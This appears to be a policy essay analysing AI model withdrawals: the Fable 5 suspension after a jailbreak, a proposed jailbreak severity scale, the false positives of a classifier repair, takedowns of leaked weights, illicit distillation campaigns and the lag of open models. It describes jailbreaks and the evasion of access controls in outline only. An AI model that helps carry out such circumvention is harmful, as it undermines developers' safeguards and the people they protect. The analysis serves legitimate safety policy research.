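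The government was meanwhile limiting access to possible substitutes. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer announced it would release its next models first to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the ones in question, went through a government preview before their wider release in July. Holding back one leading model does more good while its closest rivals are also unavailable, just as four companies withdrawing together achieve more than one. The benefit would not have lasted long. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months, though she gave no evidence for that timing.

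The 19-day suspension could prevent only the harm that would have happened during it, about 5% of a year's worth, plus whatever the repaired safeguards prevented afterwards. But Anthropic's public customers lost access to its newest model, and for the first two weeks the Glasswing partners could not use Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software.

### Where the users went

How much the suspension achieved also depends on what Fable 5's users did while it was offline. Neither Anthropic's two posts nor the reports by Fortune, Axios and S&P Global give figures on this. Many users probably switched to Opus 4.8, which needed no new account. Others may have switched to GPT-5.5 or Kimi, or waited.

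Anthropic could answer part of the question from its own records by counting how many Fable 5 users sent similar requests to Opus 4.8 in the days after the suspension. It would be more useful to count only users whose accounts it had flagged for suspected misuse, recording how many tried the same thing on another Claude model and how many became inactive. The inactive users might have given up or moved to Kimi, where Anthropic can't see them. Anthropic couldn't tell which without data from rival companies.

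### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that companies and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal it published on 30 June scores a jailbreak on four criteria. The last column applies them to Amazon's jailbreak. These are rough judgements based on public accounts, because Anthropic published no scores for it.

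| Criterion | Question | Amazon's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far beyond existing tools does it take the user? | Very low, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth of capability gain | For how many distinct offensive tasks does it work? | Low, according to Anthropic |
| Ease of weaponization | How much human effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Fairly low, because the researchers needed several manual steps |
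| Discoverability | How easily can someone obtain the technique? | Low at first, high once the press had described it |

Capability gain is a test of marginal risk. Anthropic specifies that the score is low if widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can reach the same result. Capability gain is therefore the difference between *h* and *s*, which the comparison with Opus, GPT-5.5 and Kimi in effect measured. The other criteria correspond loosely to other parts of the calculation. A technique that is easy to find will have more users, and one that is easy to turn into an attack will succeed more often.

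The proposal doesn't specify how to combine the four scores. If a company adds them, a well-known and easy jailbreak that gives nobody any new ability could still get a middling score. If it multiplies them, the same jailbreak scores zero because its capability gain is zero. Multiplying is closer to how expected harm works, but it puts great weight on the capability score, which the developer of the jailbroken model is likely to be the first to estimate.

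Another drawback of measuring against existing tools is that the same jailbreak will score lower as other models improve, even if it allows no less harm.

### The repair and its false alarms

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases.

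Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, such as a request to search a program for flaws, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. If the classifiers fail slightly, the requests that get through should come from this margin, and the dangerous abilities should stay out of reach. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and it says that Amazon's jailbreak got no further than the borderline cases.

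Anthropic admits that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. Even a low rate would affect many people, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose programmers send a million requests a day and 100 of them use Amazon's technique. A classifier that catches 99 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block about 10,000 harmless requests, or about 100 for each one it correctly blocks. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of more restricted coding and blocked questions on basic biology after Fable 5's return. Anthropic said it would try to make the system better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

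Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was right that defenders would end up with a worse model. Anthropic did block the technique with a classifier, but this leaves the model's ability to find flaws intact, and someone may well discover another way of asking.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. An honest programmer blocked by mistake therefore still gets an answer, though from a weaker model. But Anthropic says that Opus 4.8, among other models, could find every flaw described in Amazon's report and write the same exploit, so for those tasks the repair removes almost no risk. The repair is worthwhile only if its wider margin also makes it harder to reach abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, and Anthropic has not published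 any measurement of that.

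## Copies of the weights after a takedown

Kimi K2.7 mattered in Anthropic's comparison because no order to an American company could take it away from people who had already downloaded it. The argument that withdrawals are symbolic when copies remain rests on the same fact, that a capability persists after a developer publishes the model's weights. This is nearly always true in the sense that somebody still has the file, but the file does no harm until someone finds it, gets it running and gives it a harmful task.

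| Condition | What it requires | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy exists | At least one person or site has kept the file | The file itself |
| People can find it | Someone who wants the model can locate a copy | Search results, links, lists of copies |
| People can run it | The user has a suitable computer, or a company runs the model for customers | A working installation or a paid service |
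| People use it | Users give it tasks | Counts of requests or, less directly, of downloads |

Some people drop out at each stage. Suppose 60% of a withdrawn model's casual misusers could find a copy, half of those could run it, and half of those would bother to. Only 15% would then use the copy, even though it still existed. In the earlier formula, that 15% would be part of *d*, the share of a group that moves to a substitute. These figures are invented, but two takedowns, by Microsoft and by the image-model site Civitai, provide some evidence on each stage.

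### WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024 a Microsoft team released WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight language models. The team made the largest, which had 141 billion parameters, by further training Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model that the French company Mistral AI had published a week earlier. In its announcement on Hugging Face, the team claimed that WizardLM-2 came very close to a recent version of GPT-4 and was well ahead of every other open model.

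Microsoft deleted the weights a few hours later. The team apologised in a post on Hugging Face. It explained that it had not released a model for months, did not know the new release process, and had missed a required toxicity test, which checks how readily a model produces insults, threats and similar material. It promised to finish the test quickly and release the model again.

By the time Microsoft deleted the model, several people had downloaded the weights, and they uploaded them again to Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, an article by the technology news site 404 Media, concluded that nobody could now remove the model from the internet.

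The copies were easy to find. The main one, on the Hugging Face page *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, kept the model's name and original description and was still public in July 2026. The page lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone redistribute the files, so Microsoft probably had little legal basis to demand that users take the copies down.

Running a model of this size takes far more memory than an ordinary computer has, but users could pay someone else to run it. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had added WizardLM-2 to its service under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" just before Microsoft deleted the model. OctoAI kept it available and ran its own toxicity test with Vijil, a company that tests AI systems.

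Vijil gave 9,900 provocative prompts to WizardLM-2 and two Mistral models, and used another model to judge the answers. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, against 89.46 for Mixtral 8x22B, the base model Microsoft built it from. OctoAI also reports a score of 92.93 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older Mistral model trained to follow instructions. That figure looks like a mistake, because the other two totals are simple averages of the nine category scores in OctoAI's table, and the same average for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct is 98.49. WizardLM-2 therefore behaved about as well as the older model and much better than its own base.

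OctoAI's test suggests that the withdrawal would have done little to reduce toxic output, the risk Microsoft had failed to check, even if every copy had disappeared. Anyone who wanted a model that produced abuse could have used Mixtral 8x22B, which did so more readily and which Mistral had not withdrawn. However, the test didn't cover help with hacking or weapons, and OctoAI had an interest in a good result because it was selling access to the model.

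OctoAI says the deletion also caused a surge of interest, as Reddit users clamoured for a model they assumed was toxic. It gives no figures, and a free model advertised as nearly equal to GPT-4 would have attracted plenty of attention anyway.

Hugging Face's download count for the main copy of WizardLM-2 was 77,800 in July 2024, 4,050 in January 2025 and 9,808 in July 2026. The first two figures appear in lists of models published by users, djeats' *Open Source LLM* and taellinglin's *Language Models*, and the third is from the model's own page. That page labels the count as downloads in the last month. The lists don't label it, but it can't be a running total, because it fell.

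Monthly downloads fell by about 95% in six months, then more than doubled over the next year and a half. Even the later figure is only about 0.3% of the 3 million monthly downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Automated systems may fetch the same file repeatedly, while someone who saved WizardLM-2 in April 2024 never needs to download it again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face's whole download history, used internal data with duplicates removed because the public counts are less precise.

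Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to companies that run models, is a more direct measure for one group of users. In February 2026, OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024) showed customers sending the model 26 million tokens (words or parts of words) a day and receiving 2.87 million in reply. At the listed price of 48 cents per million tokens, that traffic cost about $14 a day. In May the model ranked 240th on OpenRouter by weekly use. OpenRouter still sold access to it in October 2026, two and a half years after Microsoft deleted it.

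So WizardLM-2 met all four conditions, though by 2026 it met the last only modestly. These figures don't record what people used the model for, and $14 worth of traffic could easily include a few dangerous users.

Downloads were also concentrated on one page. In early 2025, when the main copy on Hugging Face was getting thousands of downloads a month, a version converted for Apple computers, *WizardLM2-8x22B-4bit-mlx*, had 26, and another, *WizardLM-2-8x22B-4bit*, had nine. If Hugging Face had removed the main page, many users would have had to look elsewhere, at least until another copy became popular.

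Copies of a model's weights may spread quickly. Volunteers often compress a model into formats that are easier to run on different computers and post the results under their own accounts. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of models that people have altered to stop refusing requests, finds that each one is repackaged more than twice on average. Removing the original leaves those versions online. The study also observes that, in practice, a model isn't available at scale to people who build applications until someone has compressed and copied it.

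### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai is a site where people share image-generating models. In May 2025 it banned models designed to imitate real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media had repeatedly shown that people used the site to make sexual images of others without their consent. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models.

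Many of these are LoRAs, small add-on files that adjust a general image model to reproduce a particular person's appearance. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfakes on Demand*, which summarises a study of thousands of image models, reports that people can make LoRAs quickly and cheaply and generate the images on consumer computers. The study found that 96% of the models imitating real people targeted women.

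Civitai gave uploaders short notice before it removed their models. Users had begun saving models earlier that month, when the site first signalled a change of policy. They organised on the chat service Discord, and some shared software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the deleted models were on Hugging Face.

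That is roughly a tenth of the models Civitai deleted. The rest may still be on other sites or on people's own disks, and the Discord group was still finding and uploading more when 404 Media published its report. Advance notice made the models easier to save, but users also saved WizardLM-2, which Microsoft withdrew without notice.

Many of the copies had names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not bring them up. To find them, a user had to go to a separate site run by the archivists and enter the model's old name, its old Civitai address or its hash, an identifying string of characters computed from the file. The site then showed sample images and linked to the copies on Hugging Face.

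This probably stopped some casual users who didn't know the archive existed, but it didn't stop anyone who did. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that finding the material "was not difficult", and also found models on Hugging Face whose file names openly described their purpose. One of the models it examined had been there for almost five months, since well before Civitai's ban, so at least some of this material did not move there because of the ban.

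Transformer, a publication that covers AI, sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models in its article, and Hugging Face removed only some of them. In an update on 24 July 2025, Transformer reported that several remained and that Hugging Face had not banned the most prolific uploaders, whose accounts still held many similar models. A few accounts appeared to have posted much of the collection, so banning them would have removed far more models than deleting reported ones individually, although their owners could have opened new accounts.

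Neither 404 Media nor Transformer gives download counts, so it is unclear how far use fell. Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models includes each one's hash, which would let a researcher match the copies on Hugging Face to the originals and compare monthly downloads before and after the ban. If a thousand deleted models had 50,000 downloads a month on Civitai and their copies had 2,000 on Hugging Face, counted downloads would have fallen by 96% even though the copies remained available. The comparison would still miss downloads from private Discord links and models people made for themselves.

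### How open models fall out of use

People quickly stop discussing other open models, which suggests that WizardLM-2's fall in downloads was not unusual. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) covers 1,122,334 models on Hugging Face, using data from May 2022 to December 2024. Only 8.5% of the models had any public comments or user-proposed changes to their files.

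Among models whose discussions had lasted at least 100 days, the weekly numbers of comments and contributors fell steeply over the first 50 days or so after the first comment, then stayed low. Across the models, activity lasted 43 days on average. The models that attracted the most people generally lost them fastest.

Those people kept using Hugging Face. Comments across the site became nearly nine times as frequent over the period. Choksi and colleagues followed several groups, including people who run models on Apple computers, and found that each group moved on whenever a new model came out. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) describes the same pattern of an early burst of interest followed by a long decline, and models it with equations first developed for citations of scientific papers.

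A fall in comments may overstate the fall in use. Many commenters had hit a technical problem while trying to run a model. Once someone posts the solution, others can use the model without commenting.

Model use changes more slowly in scientific papers. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) examined more than 108,000 papers that cited any of 62 language models, using an AI classifier to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Use typically rose, peaked and declined. Models from 2019 peaked four years after release, those from 2022 after two years, and those from 2023 after a year and a half. Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak. Each later release year was associated with a 23% shorter lifespan, so at that rate a model released three years after another would have less than half its lifespan.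 Open and closed models released in the same year showed no clear difference.

By this measure, a model from 2023 was still gaining users more than a year after discussion of a typical model would have died down. Part of the gap is the time it takes to write and publish a paper. Scientists may also keep using an old model so that they can compare new results with earlier ones, and Trišović notes that open weights let them do this indefinitely. Fraudsters don't need comparable results, but they may stay with an older model because someone has already removed its safeguards.

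People can also stay interested in unauthorised copies. Choksi and colleagues' list of the models with the most sustained discussion includes Miqu 1 70b, a leaked Mistral model posted by an individual. In discussions on the official page for Meta's Llama 3, users whom Meta had refused access pointed one another to re-uploaded weights.

Deleting a model doesn't remove the models that people have built from it. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) identified 33,870 source models on Hugging Face and found that 1,612 of them, about 5%, had been deleted while their descendants remained on the site.

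The decline in use weakens the claim that a leaked copy will be as dangerous in three years as on the day of the takedown. It is weaker evidence for withdrawal, because people usually abandon a model for a better one. If a criminal switches from WizardLM-2 to a newer, better open model, downloads of WizardLM-2 fall but he can do more harm. Any decline that would have happened anyway is also not an effect of the takedown. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare the withdrawn model with similar models that stayed available, and the download figures for WizardLM-2 include no such comparison.

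### The campaign against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a program that security teams use to test an organisation's defences by imitating attackers. Criminals use it for real attacks, mostly with cracked copies, which are old versions with the licence checks disabled. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* links such copies to dozens of ransomware attacks on healthcare institutions and to one on the government of Costa Rica. The files had been circulating for years, and nobody could delete them from criminals' disks. Yet Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, reports that the number of unauthorised copies it observed in use fell by 80% in two years.

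In an attack, the criminal typically sends a deceptive email that installs a small program called a beacon on the victim's computer. The beacon connects to a server the criminal controls, which lets the criminal explore the victim's network. If the server goes offline, the criminal loses contact with the infected machines.

In March 2023 a US federal court allowed Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, which healthcare bodies use to share information about threats, to act against the infrastructure behind the attacks. They reported servers to the companies hosting them and seized more than 200 domain names. Britain's National Crime Agency led a separate three-year investigation with police in six other countries. It ended in July 2024 with an operation that flagged 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them (86%).

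A single round of takedowns would probably have achieved little, since a criminal can rent another server and install the same cracked copy on it. Fortra and its partners sent repeated notices until a host removed the software, then watched for it to reappear. They automated much of this process. By 2025 the average time between detecting a server and taking it down was less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra also kept changing Cobalt Strike to make new versions harder to crack.

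The speed of takedowns matters because the number of servers online at any moment equals the number criminals set up each week multiplied by how many weeks each one lasts. Suppose criminals set up 50 a week and each lasts ten weeks, so 500 are online. If takedowns cut the lifetime to two weeks, only 100 are online, a fall of 80%, even though criminals still set up 50 a week. The fall Fortra reports could therefore have happened without any criminal giving up. Shorter lifetimes would still have done some good, because they give an attacker less time to work through a victim's network.

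The 80% figure comes from Fortra, which has a commercial interest in showing that its product is hard to abuse. In its post, Fortra does not give the underlying counts or explain how it made them. Criminals may also have become better at hiding their servers, which would reduce the number of copies observed without reducing the number in use. The figure of 593 takedowns is easier to interpret, but it counts addresses, and one criminal may use many.

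Fortra says that criminals now abuse Cobalt Strike far less often, but neither Fortra nor The Record says whether they moved to other tools. For the victims, this is the most important gap in the evidence. If 80% of the criminals switched to a program that served them equally well, they do as much harm as before. If the other program was harder to use or easier to detect, the campaign prevented some attacks.

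### Which copies of a model a similar campaign could reach

Some copies of a withdrawn model have public addresses, as Cobalt Strike servers do, so someone could send takedown notices to their hosts. These include the copies on the main WizardLM-2 page on Hugging Face, at the companies that run the model for OpenRouter's customers, and on the archive site for Civitai's models. Hugging Face could also watch for deleted models to return, as Fortra does. In the Civitai case, Hugging Face removed some of the pages a journalist had reported and waited for the next report.

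Hugging Face could have used hashes to check uploads against Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models. This would have caught exact copies automatically, even if they had been renamed "Test model", because renaming a file doesn't change its hash. But compressing a model, converting it to another format or training it a little further produces a file with a new hash. Volunteers routinely do all of these for ordinary reasons, so a filter that looks only for exact copies would soon miss many versions.

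Fortra also had legal backing, because the copies it pursued were unlicensed and a court had authorised its campaign. A developer whose weights had been stolen might be able to make a similar case. But Microsoft had released WizardLM-2 under a licence that allowed redistribution, so a hosting company could reasonably have ignored a request from Microsoft to remove copies.

A model running on its owner's computer is much harder to reach than Cobalt Strike, which has to communicate with a victim's machine over an internet connection that investigators can find. A downloaded model can answer questions with the computer offline. If someone uses one at home to write a fraudulent email, investigators may trace the email, but they will find no link from it to the model.

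How many people can use a copy after a takedown depends partly on the model's size. Most people need a rented machine or a paid service to run a model with 141 billion parameters, and a persistent campaign could put pressure on the companies that provide them. A LoRA that imitates a celebrity runs on a home computer, so the same campaign could make new copies harder to find but would hardly affect anyone who already had one.

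## Distilled successors and the time a withdrawal buys

Even if a developer could erase every copy of a withdrawn model, its distilled successors would remain. The risk they carry depends on how much of the original's ability they acquired. The sooner an open-weight model would match the original anyway, the less time a withdrawal keeps that ability scarce.

### How one model learns from another's answers

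When a company distils a hosted model, engineers call that model the teacher and the company's own model the student. The work has four steps:

1. The company collects prompts that call for the ability it wants, such as thousands of programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and records the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It trains the student on the recorded prompts and answers.
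4. It tests the student on new problems and goes back to the teacher for more answers where the student is weak.

In the third step, the student goes through each recorded answer one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

**−[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(y_T)]**

Here y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and each p is the probability the student assigned to that token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The total shrinks as the student assigns higher probabilities to the teacher's tokens. Over many thousands of answers, the student learns methods it can apply to prompts the teacher was never given.

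A teacher model can also supply grades or exercises. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that DeepSeek's model could learn from the grades by trial and error. Other requests gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it.

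### What the student keeps

DeepSeek distilled its open-weight model R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, compares the results on AIME (a hard mathematics competition), MATH (a broader set of competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Parameters active at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
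|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The large student comes close to R1 on every benchmark. The small one gets 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME, and on GPQA it does little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Anyone who tested it only on MATH would badly overrate it. The scores also reflect abilities the Qwen models already had before DeepSeek trained them, so they overstate what distillation from R1 added.

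Factual knowledge seems to transfer less well. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tests of recall. Reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale practice by trial and error in addition to distillation, and a company must organise that practice itself. Distilling can save far more computing power for a company that wants one narrow skill than for one that wants the teacher's whole range. A student of a withdrawn model might therefore spot a common kind of software flaw as well as its teacher did, yet fail at a long attack that requires many skills.

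Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, because the classifiers around a hosted model are separate software that a customer can't copy by asking questions. But the same classifiers also limit what a distilled model can learn, because an answer they block, such as one about breaking into a network, never enters its training data. Ordinary programming answers still get through, and training on them can build skills that are also useful for hacking.

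### The campaigns that laboratories reported in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

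Anthropic then reported larger numbers. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) cites a letter dated 10 June in which Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba had collected more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, through almost 25,000 accounts. In a later report, Anthropic put Moonshot's total at more than 23 million between May and July. Moonshot makes Kimi K2.7, the open-weight model that matched Fable 5 on the tasks in Amazon's report. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* adds that Moonshot allegedly passed some of its own customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, relaying nearly 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

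All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and lobbies for limits on chip exports to China. It says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. It has not published the data. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that China has publicly rejected the American claims about distillation and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese developers.

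OpenAI and US agencies have made accusations similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest answers, according to Just Security. On 8 September, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models. These accusations make it more likely that large-scale distillation took place, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't quantify how much the student models gained.

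Anthropic says the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an analysis of Moonshot's next model, argues that distillation contributed relatively little at most, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training tasks. Epoch AI's essay falls between them, with a guess that distillation lets a company match a leading model with several times less computing power but probably can't make up for having ten times less. A proper test would train the same student model once with Claude's answers and once without, but nobody has published one for these models.

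### What a withdrawal does to distillation

Switching off a hosted model ends the supply of new answers, so a company that relays customers' questions to it has to stop at once. Existing students keep working, as in the Tern example, and the recorded answers can still train new ones. People also buy and sell these answers. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. Tom's Hardware describes a trade in logs of conversations from legitimate accounts, which a provider can hardly distinguish from normal use.

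Developers can also use an open-weight student as a teacher for other models. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. If Kimi K2.5 had learned from Claude, some of Claude's ability could have reached Inkling without Thinking Machines sending Claude any requests.

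A developer would also have to act very quickly to stop others from collecting enough answers to distil its model. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens of data, and thinks MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges with Claude. That is roughly 7,700 tokens per exchange, so collecting 4 billion would take about 520,000 exchanges. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, which would yield that many tokens in under a day if the exchanges were of similar length.

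At that rate, a company could gather enough for a basic student in less than a day, and the three days Fable 5 was on sale would have yielded about 1.9 million exchanges. The estimate is rough because exchanges vary in length and a broader student needs more data. It also assumes the company is ready to start on launch day. MiniMax apparently was, since Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

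A withdrawal after a week or a month would therefore come too late to stop the company from training a first student model, but it would prevent the company from collecting more answers on the tasks that student did badly. The company could ask another hosted model instead, so one developer's withdrawal probably slows distillation only a little.

### How far open models lag behind

Distillation is only one way open-weight models catch up, so the time a withdrawal buys depends on how far they lag behind the leading models overall. Epoch AI measures this lag with an index that combines results from many standard tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. The average gap was four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October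 2025.

"Not clearly better" is a generous standard, because an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the researchers' repeated re-estimates of the scores from resampled test results. When they required it to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. Both figures are averages over days. The gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears and then drops, so a particular closed model may go unmatched for much more or less than four months.

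The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability separately. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, and also had them attack simulated company networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* reports that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the long attack it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

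DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by five months on the short tasks. On the long attack it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the leaders in hacking even when it was new. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore understates how far DeepSeek's model lags. In AISI's tests of models from 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. AISI warns against drawing inferences about other abilities, so these figures don't show how soon an open model could match a closed one on, for example, biological weapons.

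Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a newer, slightly longer estimate. In October 2026, the best open model on its index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3, matched the level that the leading closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the longer estimate doesn't mean that the gap widened over the summer.

Several of these figures may be too low. Developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to well-known public tests, and Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often rely on outside companies to run the open models, and those companies may run them badly.

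The lag can also be short while the gap in ability is wide. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index and found that GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, while Fable 5 scored 60. CAISI, the US testing body, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

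### A time budget for withdrawal

Suppose an open-weight model will match a hosted model *L* months after the hosted model's release, and the developer withdraws the hosted model after *w* months. The withdrawal keeps the ability out of general reach for at most:

**L − w months, or zero if w is larger than L**

With a four-month lag, withdrawing a model after one month gains at most three months, and withdrawing it after five months gains none because anyone can already download an equivalent. The table shows the same subtraction for the other lags.

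| Ability tested | Lag in months | Withdrawn after 1 month | After 3 months | After 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, generous standard | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| General ability, strict standard | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Short hacking tasks | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Long simulated attack | almost 7 | almost 6 | almost 4 | almost 2 |
| Hacking index, October 2026 | 6–7 | 5–6 | 3–4 | 1–2 |

The time a withdrawal buys can differ between two abilities of the same model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Withdrawing it in July would have bought no time on the short hacking tasks, because GLM-5.2 had matched it on those in June. The withdrawal might have bought some time on long attacks, where GLM-5.2 had only reached the level of Opus 4.5.

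The calculation assumes that the withdrawal doesn't change the lag. Cutting off access to a teacher model could lengthen it, though probably not by much while distillers can use other hosted models. The calculation also assumes that no rival offers the same ability as a hosted service in the meantime. If one does, the withdrawal may achieve almost nothing even in the first month. Finally, it assumes that someone keeps publishing strong open models. According to Epoch AI's essay, Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases, and Meta has gone back and forth.

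The average lag is probably least reliable for the models that governments most want to withdraw, because those models tend to have jumped ahead. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line as Mythos 5. It says its results can't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. If open models take longer than usual to catch up, withdrawing such a model promptly would gain more time than the table shows.

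People without access to powerful servers may have to wait even longer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year. People who can rent a server or pay a hosting company may even spend less by using the matching model. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task at advertised prices, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

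Some of the reduction in harm from a withdrawal can last after the lag ends. In the earlier example with three groups of misusers, people who switched to a worse tool accounted for about 2.85 of the 10.8 units of harm removed each year. Once an open model fully matches the original, *s* equals *h* and those 2.85 units return. The other 7.95 units stay removed as long as the people who gave up don't start looking again, although a better substitute gives them more reason to.

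### What defenders do with the time

AISI describes the lag as "preparation time", when defenders with access to the best closed models may strengthen their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A withdrawal only postpones the harm unless defenders use the delay to repair their systems, in which case it also reduces the harm.

Suppose 1,000 waterworks run the flawed pump software from the Tern example, and a withdrawal keeps most attackers from exploiting it until an equivalent open model arrives three months later. If operators repair 20% of the remaining sites each month, 512 are still vulnerable when that model arrives, compared with 941 if they repair 2% a month. With the same three-month delay, attackers lose almost half their targets at the faster repair rate and about 6% at the slower one.

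The slower rate may be more realistic for many organisations. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open releases, who argues that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. An organisation may also have no budget for urgent repairs, or may take the withdrawal as a sign that the danger has passed.

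Defenders also have to get a repair installed before the time a withdrawal buys runs out, because a published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users in an update.

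The kind of withdrawal also matters, because AISI's argument assumes that defenders can use the most capable closed models during the delay. A complete shutdown takes those models away from both attackers and defenders, while a restriction to approved organisations, like the one that applied to Mythos 5 from 26 June, lets defenders keep searching for flaws. Some defenders could manage with open models. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July.

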